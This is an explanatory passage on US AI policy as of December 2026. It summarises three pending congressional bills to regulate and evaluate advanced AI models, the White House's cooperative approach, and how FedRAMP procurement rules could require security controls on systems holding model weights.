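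Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals before Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The FRONTIER Act would do this without setting binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, and the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Bills that haven't passed lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so if it became law in mid-2027, they would start around the end of 2028, two years from now.

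The White House has so far preferred cooperation. In June 2026 it told agencies to help guard advanced models and their data centres from foreign adversaries, according to *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The new task force discussed standards for AI developers on 12 November, according to *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (EconoTimes, 2026).

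Federal agencies could use their purchasing rules to act sooner than any of these bills would. They already buy AI services, many of which need FedRAMP certification. FedRAMP could require phishing-resistant MFA and central logging on every system that stores or runs a certified model's weights, and ask for automated evidence of compliance. At the pace of its patching rules, that would take 7 to 21 months. But FedRAMP certifies only what agencies can buy, so the requirements wouldn't cover a developer's unreleased models, which are often its most capable.
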